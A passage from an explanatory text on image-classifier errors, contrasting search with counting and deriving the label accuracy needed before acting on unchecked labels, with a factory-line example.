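Search is similar, because the user looks at the results. Someone who searches a collection for "bolo tie" and gets some pendants can skip them. Missing pictures are a greater problem. A search for "pendant" finds nothing, even in a collection full of pendants, because the classifier has no such label. A user who knows the list of labels can search for the lookalikes and pick out the pendants by eye. Counting is riskier than searching. If a museum counts its bolo ties by counting labels, nobody looks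 at the pictures, and every pendant labelled "bolo tie" is included in the total.

If nobody checks the label before it is acted on, and a right action gains one unit while a wrong one loses L units, acting on the label is worthwhile only if the share of right labels is above L/(1 + L). If 71% of labels are right, a wrong action can lose at most 2.4 times what a right one gains, and at 52% it can lose only slightly more than the gain. If a mistake loses 100 times what a right action gains, as it easily could with a diagnosis or a call to armed police, at least 99% of the labels must be right. No entry in the table of measured rates comes close to that, even with almost no out-of-set pictures, because the best network there still mislabels about one known object in ten.

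A narrower classifier might reach 99% where unfamiliar objects are rare, such as on a factory line that carries only four kinds of part under fixed lighting. Its developer would have to show this with pictures from that line, including pictures of the gloves, tools and broken parts that sometimes end up on it.
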